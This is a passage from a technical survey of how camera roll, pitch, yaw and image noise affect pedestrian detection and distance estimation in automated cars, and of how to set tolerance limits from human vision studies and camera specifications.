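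*TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 recordings from another dataset. In one of them, the car's pitch changed slowly by about 1.7° as a slope of the same angle (2.9%) levelled out, and briefly by 2.6° when the driver braked. Much of the pitch on hills does not affect distance estimates, because the car tilts with the road. On crests, the car's pitch varied by 2.3°, but the angle between the car and the ground 5 to 15 metres ahead varied by only 0.84°. In dips, the figures were 1.5° and 0.32°. Once a fixed offset was removed from each stretch of road, even a model that assumed a flat road predicted the car's pitch relative to the road with a typical error of 0.12°. That is far below the 1.15° in KITTI, perhaps because the KITTI figure includes constant calibration errors, which a garage could correct.

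For comparison, *Mind the ground* (2019) recorded a maximum roll of 3.1° and a maximum pitch of 4.5° for a rover crossing a ploughed field. A roll above about 5° on a paved road would usually mean a fault or a very unusual road.

### Roll and the size of the box

Let x and y be a pixel's position relative to the image centre, with x increasing to the right and y downwards. Turning the picture clockwise by an angle θ multiplies this position by the rotation matrix

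R(θ) = [ cos θ, −sin θ ; sin θ, cos θ ]

so that the pixel moves to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

When the image rotates 5° clockwise about its centre, a person at the centre tilts by 5° but stays in place. A person 600 pixels to the right of the centre tilts by the same angle and also moves 52 pixels down.

If a person's original box is w wide and h tall, the smallest upright box that encloses the rotated one has the dimensions

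w′ = w cos θ + h |sin θ|

h′ = w |sin θ| + h cos θ

for angles up to 90° either way. For a pedestrian box of 40 × 100 pixels, most of the growth is in width, because the tall side of the box swings outwards. At 5°, the enclosing box is 49 pixels wide and 103 tall. Its IoU with the original box, centred on the same point, is 4,000 / 5,007 = 0.80. At 10°, the IoU is 0.67.

This enlarged box is usually too big because it encloses the corners of the original box, which mostly contain background. If the person filled the original box roughly as an ellipse does, a tight box around the tilted person would hardly grow. The table compares the two boxes.

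| Roll | Box around the rotated box | Its IoU with the original box | Box around a rotated ellipse | IoU between the two new boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 43 × 101 | 0.91 | 40 × 100 | 0.91 |
| 5° | 49 × 103 | 0.80 | 41 × 100 | 0.81 |
| 10° | 57 × 105 | 0.67 | 43 × 99 | 0.71 |
| 20° | 72 × 108 | 0.52 | 51 × 95 | 0.62 |

Suppose a tester rotates the images and uses the enlarged boxes as annotations, while the detector draws a perfectly tight box around every person. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, all the detector's boxes count as correct. The stricter score uses ten thresholds, up to 0.95, and the same boxes pass only seven of them at 5° of roll and five at 10°, so the labelling convention alone would lower the detector's score by up to half.

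The same mistake also harms training. Developers who add rotated copies of their training images need new boxes for them, but the original box does not determine the outline of the object inside. *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (2021) found that most published work and software used the enlarged box. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues searched for the assumed shape whose box after rotation overlaps best, on average, with the boxes of many randomly generated shapes. The search converged on the ellipse that just fits inside the original box.

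They then trained detectors on COCO images rotated by random angles (normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15°) and tested them on rotated images whose correct boxes were calculated from the objects' exact outlines. The version in the last row also used a modified training rule, which did not penalise a box already close to the label at angles where the label was uncertain.

| Boxes used in training | AP, upright | AP at 10° | AP at 20° | AP at 30° |
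|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged box | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Ellipse | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| Ellipse and modified rule | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

At 10°, the detector trained with enlarged boxes lost 19% of its average precision (AP), while the best version lost less than 3%. Bad labels can therefore cause much of the apparent sensitivity to rotation. Kalra and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from a popular machine-learning course against rotating training images by more than 3°. That rule concerns the error in the enlarged boxes, so it doesn't show how much roll a well-trained detector can tolerate.

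COCO contains many kinds of objects, and these scores do not show how many pedestrians the detectors missed. Still, they suggest completing the rotation requirement by deriving the expected box from the person's rotated outline where annotators have traced one. Otherwise, the ellipse is a reasonable substitute.

### Pitch and yaw: finding a person but misplacing them

For the camera in Chen and colleagues' recordings, which has a focal length of about 1,870 pixels, one degree of pitch moves the picture up or down by 33 pixels. The person looks almost the same as before and is easy to find, unless part of them has left the image. (Towards the sides of a wide-angle image, pitch also makes people appear to lean. Someone 45° to the side leans by as many degrees as the camera pitches.)

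The difficulty comes when the car has to convert a box into a position. A single camera cannot measure distance directly. One common method assumes that the road is flat and uses the image row where the person's feet meet it. *CHARM3R* (2025) gives the formula, which in its simplest form is

d = H / ( (v − v₀)/f · cos δ + sin δ )

Here d is the distance, H the height of the camera above the road, v the row of the feet, v₀ the row of the image centre, f the focal length in pixels, and δ the camera's downward pitch. For a level camera, the formula reduces to d = H · f / (v − v₀).

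Take a camera 1.4 m above the road and a person 50 m away. The line from the camera to the person's feet points only 1.60° below the horizontal, so the feet are 52 pixels below the horizon. If the nose of the car dips by 0.1° and the system still assumes a level camera, the feet appear 3 pixels higher, at 1.50° below the horizontal. The estimated distance is then 1.4 / tan 1.50° = 53.3 m. If the nose rises by 0.1°, the estimate is 47.1 m. For small angles, the error is approximately

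Δd ≈ (d² / H) · Δδ

with the pitch error Δδ in radians. Because the error grows with the square of the distance, doubling the distance makes it four times as large.

| Pitch error | Person at 20 m: nose down / nose up | Person at 50 m: nose down / nose up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 20.5 m / 19.5 m | 53 m / 47 m |
| 0.5° | 22.9 m / 17.8 m | 73 m / 38 m |
| 1.0° | 26.7 m / 16.0 m | 133 m / 31 m |

Braking lowers the car's nose, so the estimated distance to a pedestrian is too long unless it is corrected for pitch. Heavy luggage in the back raises the nose and makes the estimate too short. When the pedestrian is 50 m away, a dip of 1.6° puts their feet on the assumed horizon, and the formula no longer gives a distance.

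Changes in pitch also corrupt estimates of speed. If the nose drops by 0.1° between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, a person standing 50 m away appears to move 3 m farther away, which implies a speed of 30 m/s. A tracker has to smooth out such jumps, which delays its response to real movement.

The method is also sensitive to kerbs, box position and camera roll. A kerb 10 cm high raises the feet of a person 50 m away enough to make the estimate 54 m. At 50 m, with this camera, moving the lower edge of the box by one pixel changes the estimate by about 1 m. Roll changes the estimate for people away from the centre of the image. Rolling the camera by 1° moves someone 600 pixels to the side up or down by 10 pixels. If that person is 50 m ahead, the estimate becomes either 42 m or 63 m, depending on the direction of the roll.

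Yaw has a milder effect, because a yaw error ψ shifts the estimated position of a person at distance d sideways by d · tan ψ, which grows only in proportion to distance. At 50 m, an error of 0.57° shifts the position by 0.5 m, so a system that had to place people to within 50 cm would have no margin left for other errors. The Honda's misalignment and the drift that *MambaFusion* treats as realistic are both about this size.

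Detecting a person therefore tolerates more than ten times as much rotation as estimating their position. Several degrees of pitch may not degrade the bounding box in the image, but a tenth of a degree moves the estimated position by 3 m. A requirement needs separate limits for the two tasks, because a single limit would be either stricter than detection needs or far too loose for estimating position.

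### What stereo, lidar or a known angle changes

A stereo system has two cameras side by side and calculates distance from the disparity, the difference between a person's horizontal positions in the two images. When the car pitches, both images shift together and the disparity stays the same, so stereo makes the system much less sensitive to movements of the whole car. But the system is extremely sensitive to bending of the bar or bracket that holds the cameras, which can turn one camera relative to the other and make the disparity wrong. With cameras 30 cm apart, a relative yaw of 0.01° causes a distance error of about 1.5 m at 50 m.

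Lidar measures distance directly. Zhou and colleagues explain that the car's tilt appears as a change in the person's height in a lidar-based system, but as a change in distance in a single-camera system. At 50 m, an uncorrected dip of 1° causes a lidar error of 0.87 m in height and less than 1 cm in distance. But to use lidar distances for boxes from a camera, the car has to match the lidar points to the right part of the image. A misalignment of 0.5° between the two sensors shifts the points by 0.44 m at 50 m, which is most of a person's width, so the box may contain points from a wall behind the person.

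*MambaFusion* measured this effect by rotating the camera's assumed position and leaving the lidar's unchanged. At 0.5°, the combined system kept 96.7% of its overall detection score, or 98.1% with an added module that learns to realign the two sensors. The module's advantage grew from 1.6 points to 6.5 at 2°. These scores are averages over all kinds of objects, including cars and lorries, for which an error of half a metre matters less than for a pedestrian.

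A system with a single camera can remove the distance error by entering its current pitch as δ in the distance formula, but it has to know that pitch precisely. Zhang and colleagues estimated the tilt of the road relative to the camera from the car's recent motion. Their average error was 0.39°, against 3.02° for an earlier method that used images. If all of that 0.39° were pitch, a person at 50 m would appear anywhere between 40 and 66 m away. Online recalibration can remove constant errors, but it has to do so while the tilt changes from moment to moment.

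A person's apparent height is another clue to distance, and pitch barely changes it, but the system has to guess the person's real height. If it assumes 1.7 m, a child 1.2 m tall standing 35 m away appears to be 50 m away.

### Why networks do not follow a rotation

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so when the image shifts, the filters' responses shift with it. Pitch and yaw mainly shift the image, so they do little harm to pedestrian detection. An ordinary network has no similar way to handle roll, which rotates the image. The edge of a leg is then no longer quite vertical, and a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to it less strongly.

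A small rotation changes a single filter's response only slightly. Across a filter 3 pixels tall, an edge tilted by 5° shifts sideways by a quarter of a pixel. But in a person 100 pixels tall, the same tilt moves the head nearly 9 pixels sideways relative to the feet, about a fifth of the person's width. Later layers combine heads, torsos and legs in the arrangement they learned from the training images, where nearly everyone is upright. Transformers have the same limitation, since they also learn where patches normally lie relative to each other.

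Tolerance to roll therefore has to come from training or a special design, and training does not provide it automatically. *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of a YOLO detector that finds the ends of apples, notes that Ultralytics, a widely used YOLO package, leaves random rotation of training images off by default. Turning on rotation of up to 15° slightly lowered average precision on the study's own test images, from 0.921 to 0.912. A developer who judges only by an ordinary test set could reasonably leave rotation off without learning how the detector handles a tilted camera.

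*Rotational Rectification Network* (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes an add-on for detecting pedestrians from phones, drones and construction vehicles, whose cameras can tilt steeply. The add-on estimates how far the image has turned and rotates the detector's internal feature map back before the detector looks for upright people.

To estimate the angle, the add-on rearranges its features on a polar grid whose axes are distance from the centre and angle, in steps of one degree. Rotating the image then only shifts the features along the angle axis, and convolutional layers handle shifts well. The add-on combines these features with ordinary ones, and a final layer outputs the angle. The detector then returns tilted boxes that fit the tilted people.

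For their main test, Weng and colleagues used images from the Caltech dataset, which Dollár and colleagues recorded from a car in ordinary traffic. They rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90° either way, which gave 42,786 training images and 4,024 test images. RPN-BF, a strong pedestrian detector at the time, had a log-average miss rate of 83.3% on the rotated test images. The add-on reduced this to 57.6%. Weng and colleagues report a 44.6% improvement, but they divided the gain by the lower miss rate. Relative to the original 83.3%, the reduction is 31%. Adding rotated images to the training data helped less. Faster R-CNN started at 89.8% and improved by only about a tenth with the add-on.

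The design suits cameras that can end up at any angle, but it is less promising for a car. The add-on's angle estimates were off by 15.8°, several times the roll that a car normally reaches. On the original upright images, it made the two detectors 1% and 3% worse, partly because it sometimes rotated people who were already upright. The test angles were spread evenly over 180°, so only about one image in nine had a roll of less than 10°. The high miss rates therefore mostly reflect people who appear nearly sideways, and they can't be used to estimate miss rates at 2° or 5°.

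### Measurements at small angles

Few data exist on pedestrian detection at roll angles between 1° and 10°, the range that matters for cars. Researchers have mostly tested larger angles, other objects or other tasks.

*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) rotated 5,000 COCO images in steps of 5° and ran an SSD detector on them, counting an image as a failure if average precision fell by more than 0.05. The detector was sensitive even to small rotations, far more so than an image classifier in the same study. Rotations of at least 10° changed the classifier's answer for more than a tenth of the images.

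The study warns against comparing the two, because the detector was already less accurate and the detection score is more fragile. Labelling may have added to the failures, since the study rotated its images with a software library that Kalra and colleagues list among those that enlarge the bounding box. With such labels, even a perfect detector could have failed many of the tests.

Newer work has not filled the gap. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) rotated images of people by 5°, 10°, 15° and 25°, but it tested software that locates joints and facial features, using pictures of sign-language interpreters and film scenes. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compared how well YOLO models withstand distorted images and raised the concern that rotation can reduce image quality and skew the results.

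Rotating an image in software blurs fine detail and averages away some noise, because the software calculates each new pixel from several original ones. A tester can check how much this affects detection by rotating an image by 5° and back again. Any detections lost in the restored image are due to the processing, not the angle.

The best available clue is therefore the 3% loss at 10° of rotation in Kalra and colleagues' best detector, which was trained on rotated images. A pedestrian detector with similar training could plausibly tolerate several degrees. The result does not support the same assumption for a detector trained only on upright people, or for people 30 pixels tall, whose results are not separated out in the COCO average.

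### Misaligned cameras

More measurements exist for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, especially with cameras on roadside poles. *BEVHeight++* (2023) applied random roll and pitch offsets to such cameras, with a standard deviation of 1.67°, and transformed the images and calibration data to match. Average precision for vehicles fell from 50.7% to 16.4% for one detector and from 60.8% to 9.5% for another. The detectors had probably learned to rely on the camera positions in their training data, since outdated calibration cannot explain losses that occurred when the calibration data still matched the images. A trained network needs training on different angles as well as the correct camera angle, while the simple distance formula needs only the correct angle.

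Du, He and Lu (2026) studied smaller errors in *RECO*, drawing random yaw from a distribution with a spread of 0.5°. Even though they retrained every detector under these conditions, average precision for pedestrians in the easiest category was only 5% to 16%. For cars, it was 31% to 70%.

Geometry explains part of the gap between pedestrians and cars. At 50 m, a yaw error of 0.5° moves a box sideways by 0.44 m. A pedestrian's box 0.6 m wide then has an IoU of only 0.16 with the correct box, below the pedestrian threshold of 0.25, so the pedestrian counts as missed even if the detector found them perfectly in the image. A car's box 1.8 m wide still has an IoU of 0.61, above the car threshold of 0.5. Pedestrians are also harder to place than cars even when the calibration is exact.

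Tests of complete cars also cannot easily separate finding a pedestrian from placing one. Ascential's *The importance of ADAS calibration for collision prevention and road safety* (2025) describes track tests of a 2024 Nissan Altima. According to Autobody News' *Testing indicates ADAS may also drift or need calibration after normal use*, an Ascential brand commissioned the tests, and improper calibration made the car fail key criteria for pedestrian emergency braking. Collision Repair Mag reports that the uncalibrated car detected no pedestrians, while the properly calibrated one avoided every collision. Autobody News' *New Whitepaper Finds Precise ADAS Calibrations Key to Safety* adds that performance varied considerably when technicians misplaced the calibration targets by as little as 1°.

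Ascential has a commercial interest in calibration. The tests also involved the car's radar as well as its camera. If a car failed to brake, its detector may have missed the dummy, or it may have found the dummy but placed it outside the car's path or at a position that did not match the radar's. The tests are a good reason to set tight limits on alignment, but they are not evidence that a detector misses people when the image rotates by 1°.

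## Setting the limits by what people can still see

Automated vehicles take over a task that people do by eye, so one way to set a tolerance range is to measure how much noise and rotation people tolerate and require at least as much of the detector. Hu and colleagues proposed this in 2020, arguing that a machine should withstand any change to an image that would not alter what a person perceives.

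If people still recognise a pedestrian in a noisy picture, the picture contains enough information to detect the pedestrian, and a detector that misses them has failed to use it. A machine may also find usable information where people fail, so human performance sets a minimum for the tolerance range, not a maximum.

People cannot see some changes to an image, and they can see others but still recognize what the image shows. If nobody can see a change, it clearly should not affect the detector. Hu and colleagues hold that someone has to argue separately for each type of visible change that the detector should tolerate it.

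### A search for invisible noise

Under the 2020 proposal, an engineer writes a requirement in three steps. The engineer first uses research on human vision to decide which outputs are invariant and which are equivariant, then writes the change as a formula, as in the noise requirement drafted earlier. Finally, the engineer searches for the range by gradually raising the variance and checking each time whether people would notice.

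For this check, Hu and colleagues used a model of human vision instead of people. The model, called the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), estimates whether the difference between an altered image and the original is visible. Using one street scene from Berkeley DeepDrive, a driving dataset, they estimated that noise is invisible at variances from 0 to 0.067. They then gave YOLOv4 the same scene with noise of variance 0.001. The detector found a car it had missed before, but it now labelled a sign as a traffic light. They concluded that this version of YOLOv4 would be unsafe in an automated car.

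The upper end of the interval cannot be the limit of visibility, because nobody could overlook noise that strong. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means σ = 0.26, or 66 grey levels, which is level 4 of the common corruptions. Before clipping, this noise would shift about a third of all pixel values by more than a quarter of the range from black to white.

Hu and colleagues do not state their pixel scale, but it much more likely runs from 0 to 1 than in grey levels. If they meant squared grey levels, σ would be 0.26 grey levels, which really is invisible. But the noise in the YOLOv4 test, which changed the detector's output, would then have σ = 0.03 grey levels and would have disappeared when the image was rounded to whole levels.

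The demonstration itself is more convincing. On that scale, its noise had σ = 0.032, or 8 grey levels, which is easy to miss in a busy street scene but might show in a clear sky. However, it used only one image and one draw of noise, so it can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails.

### Measuring visual change

In 2022, Hu and colleagues let people decide what is tolerable and kept the vision models only as a measuring scale. They needed such a scale because the same σ does more harm in one picture than in another. Their measure, visual change (Δv), runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for the loss of all visual information:

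Δv = 0, if VSNR = ∞ or VIF > 1

Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

An infinite VSNR is a prediction that nobody will see the change. VIF, or visual information fidelity, is the amount of information a person could extract from the altered image divided by the amount in the original. It exceeds 1 if the change improves the picture.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, explain how VIF works. It splits both images into layers of coarse and fine detail, and represents the limits of human vision as a little extra noise in each layer. For added noise and a single layer, the calculation reduces to

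VIF = ln(1 + s²/(σ² + e²)) / ln(1 + s²/e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the picture's own detail and e that of the noise in the eye and brain. The table assumes e² = 2, with s, σ and e all in grey levels out of 255.

| Added noise (σ) | Grey levels | Δv in a high-contrast area (s = 30) | Δv in a low-contrast area (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
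| 0.26 | 66 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

These values apply to fine detail. Noise averages out in the coarser layers, so Δv is lower for a complete image. The table also shows that a fixed limit on Δv permits less noise in a dim, flat scene than in a sunlit one, which is a strength of the measure.

Δv describes the whole image, and this same property makes it risky for pedestrians. Suppose a person in dark clothes stands in a low-contrast corner of a street full of bright, sharp detail. At σ = 0.02, the whole image has lost less than half of its fine detail, but the area around the person has lost three quarters. Engineers who use Δv should calculate it inside each pedestrian's box.

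### How much noise people tolerated

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern appeared between photographs. The short display and the noise pattern limit how far the brain can reprocess a picture, which makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. The method comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018).

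The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Hu and colleagues used a hazard checklist to help choose eight ways of altering them. For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures and others judged the originals, which gave 80,000 answers in all. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

They then sorted the pictures by Δv and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The human-tolerated range is every Δv below that point. For Gaussian noise, the limit was 0.91, as was a second limit based on whether people gave the same answer as they did for the original. The table gives the accuracy limits for Gaussian noise and five other changes, with results from a second experiment on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels.

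| Change | Limit on Δv, ImageNet | Limit on Δv, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not measured |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not measured |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |

People tolerated less distortion in the small pictures every time. A pedestrian 30 pixels tall has about as much detail as a CIFAR-10 picture, so a limit of 0.91 is probably too generous for distant pedestrians. Hu and colleagues found that their limits hold for other samples of similar images, but they warn against applying the limits to a different kind of image.

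A Δv of 0.91 doesn't correspond to a fixed σ, but it is clearly a lot of noise. Shen and colleagues found that the Gaussian noise in the common corruptions, with σ from 0.08 to 0.38, almost always produces a Δv above 0.5. To convert the limit to a σ, an engineer could add increasing noise to images from the car's camera, record the σ at which each image reaches a Δv of 0.91, and set the requirement near the lowest of these values.

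The limit also depends on how many people took part, because a small experiment can fail to detect a small loss of accuracy. Suppose 5,000 answers are split evenly among 40 intervals of Δv, with 125 in each, and people answer correctly for about 95% of the original images. Accuracy in an interval then has to fall below about 92% before the difference is statistically significant, so errors could rise from 5% to almost 8% within the "tolerated" range. With ten times as many answers, a fall to 94% would be significant, and the range would shrink even though human eyesight had not changed.

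### Why every network failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-classification networks against these limits, six of them with Gaussian noise. None passed any of the requirements, though much of this result is due to the pass rule.

Let L be the network's accuracy on the original images minus its average accuracy on images altered within the human-tolerated range, and let SE be the standard error of L. A network passes if

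L + 1.645 · SE ≤ 0

so it has to show with 95% confidence that it lost nothing at all. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost 0.0045 under Gaussian noise, a little under half a percentage point, with a stated standard error of 0.0061. The left side comes to 0.0145, so it failed.

A network with no true loss would fail this test about 95% of the time. Its measured L would vary around zero, and it would pass only if L fell at least 1.645 standard errors below zero, which has a 5% chance of happening. Testing more images does not help, because L varies less as the standard error shrinks. In effect, the rule requires a network to do better on noisy images than on clean ones. With this standard error, ResNet50 could not have passed even if it had been right on every noisy image. It was right on 99.53% of the originals, so it could gain at most 0.47 percentage points, and the rule required a gain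 of 1.0.

The standard error also looks too large. Hu and colleagues calculated it from the variation between batches of 50 images, although their averages come from 200 batches, or 10,000 pairs of images. If the pairs were independent, the difference between accuracies of 99.5% and 99.1% would have a standard error of about 0.0012. ResNet50's loss of accuracy is nearly four times that, so it was probably real, but small.

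Adding a margin would fix the rule. The engineer decides in advance how much loss is acceptable, for example 0.01, and the network passes if L + 1.645 · SE ≤ 0.01. With the smaller standard error, ResNet50 scores 0.0065 and passes. A network with no true loss would pass almost every time with the smaller standard error but only about half the time with the larger one, so the margin works only if there are enough test images. If a detector misses 8% of pedestrians in clean images, the same margin would allow it to miss up to 9% in noisy ones.

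The statistical test in the human experiment cannot detect small losses in performance, so people are in effect allowed a loss of perhaps three points, while the detector is inconsistently allowed none. Stating one margin for both would fix this, and the range of noise and rotation that people are judged to tolerate would no longer depend on the size of the experiment.

Two other features of the test make it too lenient for pedestrians. L is an average over the whole range, so good results in light noise can offset very poor results near the limit. The noise requirement drafted earlier avoids this because it applies to every σ separately. Accuracy also counts correct "not car" answers, so if cars were rare among the test images, a network could miss many of them and still score 99%. For pedestrians, the comparison should use the miss rate at several fixed noise levels.

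### Comparing people and networks over the whole range

Shen and colleagues dropped the single limit and compared accuracy at every level of visual change. They tested 7,718 people, again through Mechanical Turk and with 200-millisecond displays, on 14 kinds of corruption. Participants now chose among 16 categories. Plotting accuracy against Δv gives one curve for people and one for each network, and two measures summarise the difference:

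HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

MRSI = (area by which the network leads) / (area under the network's curve)

The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) is 1 if the network does at least as well as people across the whole range. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is above 0 if the network does better than people anywhere in the range. Suppose people average 85% over the whole range. A network does worse than people in some parts, which lowers its average by 10 points, and better in others, which raises it by 2. The network then averages 77%, with an HMRI of 1 − 10/85 = 0.88 and an MRSI of 2/77 = 0.03. The 2-point lead does not raise the HMRI, which still reflects the full 10-point shortfall.

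Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. Three did for consistency, meaning their answers under noise matched their original ones at least as well as people's did. The same three were more accurate than people, but only above a Δv of about 0.85, where human accuracy falls quickly. People were more accurate in lighter noise, which matters more on the road. The gap between people and networks was largest for blur.

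Shen and colleagues also found that people respond almost identically to Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise of equal Δv. An engineer could therefore measure human tolerance once and reuse it for all four. The detector still needs a separate test with each, because networks reacted to them differently. In an extreme case, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It did no better than chance on images with uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

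Newer networks have caught up with people in some tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 of them with 19 people, who had up to 2.5 seconds to view each picture, and the best networks matched or beat the best participants. However, the pictures had artificial distortions such as mosaics and pasted-on stickers, and no camera noise. Li and colleagues chose these distortions because the huge collections of web images used to train networks already include ordinary noise and blur. A network may therefore score well on noisy pictures because its training images had similar noise, which helps a car only if its camera produces the same kind. The detector in a car is also usually much smaller than the best of these networks because it must process every camera image in real time.

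People and networks can be equally accurate but succeed on different pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed 31 networks and ranked distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. Agreement about which pictures were hard was higher among people than between people and almost any network. In strong uniform noise, agreement between people and convolutional networks was close to chance level.

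So a detector could match the average human score and still miss pedestrians that any driver would see. Counting the pedestrians that nearly all viewers find but the detector misses would test the original argument more directly.

### From photographs to the road

Deciding whether a photograph shows a car is much easier than finding a pedestrian. The object in an ImageNet photograph is usually large and near the centre, and the viewer knows what to look for. A pedestrian can be small, partly hidden and anywhere in the scene. Hu and colleagues say their definitions also apply to detection, with a detection score in place of accuracy, but they leave the necessary human experiments to future work.

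An experiment to measure what people can still see would not be expensive, since 5,000 judgements of 200 milliseconds each add up to 1,000 seconds of viewing. Participants could look at street scenes, half of them without a pedestrian, and click on any pedestrian they see. There should be separate limits for pedestrians 100, 50 and 30 pixels tall, because noise hides the smallest first.

A harder objection is that people also fail to see pedestrians in the dark. The human-tolerated range describes how much worse an image may become than an original that people can recognise. If a night image hardly shows the pedestrian, adding noise barely affects how well people recognise it, so the requirement is easy to meet. And if drivers already overlook pedestrians at night, a detector needs to do better than they do.

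The usual answer is to treat the human standard as a minimum and add a maximum miss rate at night. This is sound, but it means that human performance does not determine the limit in the conditions where camera noise is strongest. Photographs on a bright screen are also a poor substitute for a dark road, because they already reflect the camera's exposure, noise and processing. An experiment on night driving would need real night images and a reliable record of where the pedestrians stood.

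Paid online viewers also differ from attentive drivers. Geirhos and colleagues worked in a laboratory because Mechanical Turk gives too little control over display time, screen settings, viewing angle and attention. Both studies that used Mechanical Turk screened out people who failed test questions. Shen and colleagues chose it because they wanted to measure an average person's performance, but a car maker might reasonably aim for that of a careful driver rather than an average one.

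Viewing time probably matters more. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), participants recognised 98.9% of rotated objects with unlimited time, but fewer when they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. A driver who looks at the road for several seconds can tolerate more noise than someone who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds, so a limit based on short displays is too low for the detector. But a driver checking a mirror may see less than the participants did. Testing several viewing times, including one of a second or more, would show how much the limit changes.

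### Recognising rotated people and scenes

Δv does not work for rotation because VIF compares the two images position by position. A turn of a few degrees hardly bothers a viewer but would register as a severe loss of information. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to changes in pixel values. The 2020 proposal lists rotation among the changes a detector should follow but gives no range of angles. A human limit for rotation has to come from experiments with rotated images.

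In the most relevant experiment, Rousselet, Macé and Fabre-Thorpe (*Is it an animal?*, 2003) showed 24 adults photographs of natural scenes for about 23 milliseconds and asked them to lift a finger if they saw a human face. The pictures of people ranged from close-ups to whole bodies in the distance, and half the pictures were upside down. Misses more than doubled, from 2.5% of the people in upright pictures to 6.1% in inverted ones, but the rotation was a half-turn and the glimpse was extremely short. Responses to inverted pictures took only 23 milliseconds longer.

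Other experiments included smaller turns. In *Animals roll around the clock*, participants looked towards whichever of two scenes contained an animal, and their speed and accuracy barely changed across 16 orientations. *From upright to upside-down presentation* reports that people told faces from houses with about 94% accuracy, and that rotation did not affect accuracy at any of eight angles. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people named objects significantly less accurately after a half-turn but not after a quarter-turn. There were only four participants for each angle, so a modest loss after a quarter-turn could have gone undetected.

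Rotation impairs people's performance more when the task is harder than noticing that something is there. *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones* cites earlier findings that people name objects more slowly and less accurately the further the objects are from upright. Rotation also slows search. In *Are social interactions preferentially attended in real-world scenes?*, participants took 4.2 seconds to notice a change to a person in an upright scene and 5.2 seconds in an inverted one. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that extra second.

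None of these experiments tested the roll of 1° to 5° that cars normally reach. But if people lose only a few percentage points when a scene is upside down, they are unlikely to lose a measurable amount at 5°. The human standard sets no practical upper limit on roll for detection, so by that standard a detector should find pedestrians at every angle the car can reach. The engineer has to work out the largest such angle from the vehicle and its roads.

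People who lean or have fallen are a different case, because the scene around them stays upright. The closest evidence comes from Ollikka and colleagues, who tested people and networks on single objects turned in three dimensions against an empty background. Four of the five image-classification networks recognised every upright object, and the fifth missed one. On the turned objects, the best of them scored 70.1%, against 98.9% for people with unlimited time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, since another network had already got almost half of the turned pictures wrong. On the rest, the best network scored 82% and people almost 100%. One general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 97.7% on the full set of turned objects, so not all networks share the weakness.

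The human standard cannot be used to set the much stricter limit on pitch, because that limit comes from estimating distance. In all these experiments, participants judged whether something was present, what it was or whether it had changed, but never how far away it was.

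## Setting the limits from camera faults and operating conditions

Human performance gives no usable noise limit for dark roads, where drivers miss pedestrians too, and no practical limit on roll. An engineer can set both limits from the hardware instead, by requiring the detector to tolerate every image that the specified camera, mounted and aged within its specification, can deliver inside the ODD. The camera supplier guarantees that noise and roll will stay within stated limits, and the detector's developers guarantee that it works up to those limits. If the developers' limits are lower than the supplier's, some cars will produce images that nobody has required the detector to handle.

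Engineers can change either the hardware or the detector to meet the limits. A tighter bracket or a larger sensor reduces what the detector has to tolerate, and a cheaper camera increases it. But the hardware may allow more noise or rotation than any detector could tolerate. If a camera within its specification can produce a night image in which the pedestrian is not visible, the remedy is a better camera, more light or a narrower ODD.

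Specifications can also be too loose. *Sensitivity Analysis of AI Based Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that optical aberrations, small errors in how a windscreen bends light, can significantly harm a network's performance, and that existing optical requirements for windscreens in front of driver-assistance cameras are insufficient. A windscreen could therefore meet those requirements and still distort the image enough to harm the detector's performance.

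### Listing what can disturb the camera

Reliability engineers use a parameter diagram, or P-diagram, to list everything that can push a system away from its ideal behaviour. They call each influence a noise factor, whether it is a loose bracket or a hot sensor. In *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors*, Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella (2020) adapted the method to vehicle sensors, starting with lidar. In *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) applied it to cameras and identified 30 noise factors in five groups.

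| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Piece to piece | Differences between cameras as built | Sensor out of line with the lens, unusually high dark current |
| Change over time | Ageing | Ageing electronics, a mounting that vibration has loosened |
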